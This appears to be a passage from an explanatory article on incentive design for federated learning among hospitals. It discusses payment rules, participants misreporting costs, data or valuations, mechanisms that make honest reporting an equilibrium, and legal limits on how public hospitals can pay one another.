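Both rules depend on each participant's payoff in money, and a hospital has a reason to understate its own. Suppose the three hospitals have 20 measurements each, but C treats ten times as many patients, so the model is worth 18.33 to C and 1.833 to each of the others. Their Shapley values are equal, at 7.33, because their data are equally useful. Under the Shapley rule, C would pay 11, and A and B would receive 5.5 each. That would leave C with 7.33, when it would have had 15 by working alone. If C claimed to value the model as little as A does, it would owe nothing. The externality rule would charge C only 1, if 60 measurements were the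 best total, but C could also lower that charge by understating the model's value to it.

Costs are also hard to verify. Witt and colleagues argue that when rewards depend on reported costs or data sizes, a selfish participant does best by reporting the most favorable figures without doing the work. The externality mechanism uses messages to avoid relying on reported costs, but its guarantee holds only once the participants reach an equilibrium.

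The weights w_ij are just as uncertain. Ten hospitals have 90 of them, not counting each hospital's weight of 1 on itself. Testing every model at every hospital gives rough estimates, if the hospitals report the results honestly.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study a group in which only the participants know what kind of data they have. Each needs its error to stay below a threshold. In one example, Alice mostly sees one type of case and Bob another, and both need a model that handles both types. If each sees the other's type 2% of the time, one record from each is usually enough. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 50 records on average to see his type. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only their own contribution.

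A planner could prevent this by assigning each participant a number of records based on the data it reports having, but participants might misreport their data to get less work. Procaccia and colleagues solve this by reimbursing each participant's whole cost, plus or minus a fixed amount. Participants then care only about whether the model is good enough, so they have nothing to gain by lying. For two participants and the approximate method used to assign the work, they prove that no other payment based only on the assigned amounts keeps reports honest. The money has to come from a funder or from fixed fees, which may not cover the cost. The payments in Alkarmi and colleagues' mechanisms always balance, but participants whose data are private could manipulate the weights.

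Participants can also manipulate the updates they send. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) describes payments that sum to zero and make the gain from a false update shrink to nothing as training continues. In earlier payment schemes, the total gain from cheating could grow without limit.

*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton et al., 2025) proves that even in a problem as simple as estimating averages together, no nontrivial mechanism can guarantee that honest reporting is a participant's best choice, or that joining benefits them, regardless of what the others do. A group has to settle for rules under which joining and reporting honestly are in each participant's interest as long as the others follow the rules too.

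Unlike a company, a public hospital may not be allowed to spend its care budget on another hospital's data, or to accept money for what a model learned from patient records. This depends on national budget and health-data law, which Alkarmi and colleagues don't discuss. If cash is impossible, A could label scans for the group or run its server, which would count as payment if B and C agree on what the work is worth. A health ministry that funds all three could also adjust their grants and reimburse each hospital's data collection costs without asking A to pay C.
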